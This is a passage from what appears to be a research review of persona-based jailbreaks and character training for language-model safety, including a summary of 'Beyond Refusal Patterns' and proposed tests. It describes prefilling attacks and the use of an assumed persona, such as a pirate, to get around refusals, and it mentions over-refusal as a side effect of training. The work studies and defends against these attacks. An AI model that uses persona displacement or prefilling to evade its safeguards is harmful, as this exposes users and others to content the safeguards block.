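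The loss compares whole replies rather than only their safety, so it also penalizes a pirate who refuses in his own voice for not sounding like the Assistant. The model could lower the loss by dropping the pirate persona whenever a request is harmful. Comparing only the total probability of safe replies would let the character keep his voice.

### Training a safe character into the weights

Pang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Refusal Patterns*, took the opposite approach and trained one character thoroughly. They had a language model invent a fictional person who is honest, kind, polite and principled. They generated this person's answers to questions, checked that the answers fitted the character and rewrote them as varied scenarios. They then fine-tuned models on the results.

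Most of the questions were about personality and values rather than harmful requests. The team adapted 300 statements from a Big Five questionnaire, 60 items from another personality test and 249 questions from a survey of social values, and added a few jailbreak prompts with refusals. They chose personality questions because the answers reveal who is speaking, which applies the reasoning of the persona selection model to the choice of training data. Agreeing with a statement about keeping promises suggests a principled speaker rather than a selfish one, whereas both would give the same answer about the boiling point of water.

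The experiments covered four base models and two chat models. Most of the base models became substantially safer, while the benefit was less general for models that already had safety training. Compared with ordinary fine-tuning on refusals, the method usually made models more resistant to unfamiliar kinds of jailbreak and caused less over-refusal. It also gave more protection against prefilling attacks, in which an attacker writes the first words of the model's reply so that it starts by complying.

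The prefilling result suggests that the training did more than teach the model to open with "I cannot". A principled character would still object after someone else had written a bad first sentence for it. To show that the character made the difference, an experimenter would need to keep the refusals and replace the personality answers with those of a neutral character. The scenarios in the training data could also have helped by making the examples more varied.

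A model that resists unfamiliar jailbreaks may not keep refusing when it plays an unfamiliar character. If refusal is specific to each character, training a principled character into the weights makes that character safer, but a prompt that successfully replaces it with a pirate could still remove the protection. The best test would be to confirm that the model plays the pirate convincingly in harmless conversation, and then give it a harmful request.

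### Model-wide safety or a stronger default character

If a model gives fewer harmful replies under personas, its refusal may now extend to every character. It may also be that the Assistant has become harder to displace, much as activation capping holds a model near the Assistant during a conversation. Or the model may still play other characters but have learned to return to the Assistant when it detects harm.

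| What training changed | Harmless role-play | Who refuses a harmful request | Refusal if steering keeps the character in place |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal extends to every character | as good as before | the character | continues |
| The Assistant is harder to displace | worse | the Assistant | falls |
| Harm brings back the Assistant | as good as before | the Assistant | falls |

Good scores on harmless role-play would therefore not show that safety is model-wide. The last column is the most informative, but the experiment would need random directions as a control, because steering even in a random direction can weaken refusal.

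Overall safety scores can't distinguish between these possibilities either. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) introduces an open-weight model with 501 billion parameters that refuses or redirects 88.9 per cent of harmful requests and complies with 81.5 per cent of harmless ones. Those figures average over types of harm and turns of conversation, combine refusals with redirections, and would be the same whether the safe replies came from one character or many.

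Measuring the refusal direction before and after training would give more detail. Chua and colleagues made a related measurement with HARC, which restored the refusal signal under a persona attack. But HARC's loss directly rewards a strong refusal signal, so this result doesn't show that other methods work the same way.

A stronger refusal signal would also fit all three rows of the table. An experimenter would need to measure both the refusal signal and the model's position on the Assistant Axis at the same time. If the signal rose during role-play while the position stayed the same, the character would probably still be in place when the model refused. If both moved together, the Assistant may have returned. For closed models such as Gemini 2.5 Flash, outside researchers can compare replies, but only the developers can make these measurements, because they require access to the activations.
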